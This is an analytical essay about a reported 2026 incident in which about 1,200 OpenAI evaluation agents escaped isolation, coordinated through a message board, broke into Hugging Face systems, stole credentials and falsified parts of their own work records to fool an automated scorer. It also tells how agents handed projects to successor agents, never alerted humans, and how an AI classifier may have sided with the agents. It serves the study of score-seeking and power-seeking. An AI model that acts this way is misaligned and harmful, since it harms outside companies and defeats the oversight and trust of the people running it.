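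Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

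Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents hoped to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Early press coverage had instead described a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's data for material that would help them pass.

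OpenAI's scorer did not check the agents' records, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the text it already had. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore largely an attempt to defeat a safeguard that the agents wrongly believed was part of OpenAI's scoring.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

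| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Wider access or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or earlier records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

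The agents gained access to private database records and private file collections, which they shared with one another. They found little that helped them with the scorer. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the test ended their runs. The next day Hugging Face shut out the rest. Some of the remaining agents waited for their access to return. Others had gone back to attacking one of OpenAI's internal systems, where they obtained an administrator's credentials.

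Most agents understood that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few objected. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access because it considered this manipulative. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

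### How much the agents resembled fitness-seekers

Both the agents' interest in scoring and their lack of interest in deceiving people fit Mallen's account well. At least 20% of the agents studied wanted to alter the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. When they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from humans, although agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks.

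Their cooperation fits the description of fitness-seekers less well, because fitness-seekers are supposed to be selfish. Many agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own task so that others could learn from the result. Agents sometimes pressed each other to accept such sacrifices, and several spoke of a duty to the "collective".

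Some of this could have more ordinary explanations. An agent that thought the scorer would reject it anyway had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher noted that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, and they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. Even so, the incident is a reason not to rely on selfishness to stop score-seeking systems from working together.

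It also makes short horizons less reassuring. An agent with a limited budget could not have carried out a project lasting several days alone, but agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to newer ones, so the group's projects lasted longer than many of the agents that worked on them. One agent handed its research to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others.

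### What each side can claim

Someone who agrees with Mauricio can point out that the harm to Hugging Face came entirely from the agents' unauthorized access. If they had pursued the same score without acquiring anything, they would have failed or cheated on a test, and no outside company would have been harmed. Instrumental convergence also predicts the interest in wider access and credentials that 66 of the 100 agents expressed. Under Carlsmith's definition this looks like misaligned power-seeking, because OpenAI did not intend it and it seems to have come from a fault in what the agents were pursuing.

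Those who think the first story is a separate threat can reply that calling the agents power-seekers hides the reason for their behaviour. Almost all of them were trying to find out how they would be scored. If OpenAI had told them it would accept the answers they already had, most would probably have had no reason to attack anyone. On this view, the incident was a measurement failure, and the break-in was incidental. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do.

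Both descriptions can be true, because one concerns the cause and the other the path. The idea of a separate threat needs a case in which a bad measure leads to serious harm without power-seeking, and the incident doesn't provide one. In this respect it fits Mauricio's view better. It also supports the claim that systems acquire power as a means to a score more strongly than the laboratory experiments do, since the access was supposed to help with what the agents were pursuing.

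The agents pursued a score during an evaluation, but the cause is uncertain because the investigators did not examine how training had produced that tendency. It may have come from flawed feedback that rewarded cheating, or from good feedback that taught the models to care about passing tests, which would make it goal misgeneralisation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

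The incident also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the message board. Most of those had impossible tasks, and the whole exercise was about breaking into software. However, of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in.

The investigators' account of the agents' motives may be too kind. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view when reading their records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

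The evidence is weakest on lasting control, which matters most to the dispute. The investigation stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI has said that the intrusion into its own systems continued after that date. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Most importantly, each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. To learn whether such agents would keep power they had gained to improve a score, researchers would have to let them continue, with their access still working, after that power could no longer affect the score.
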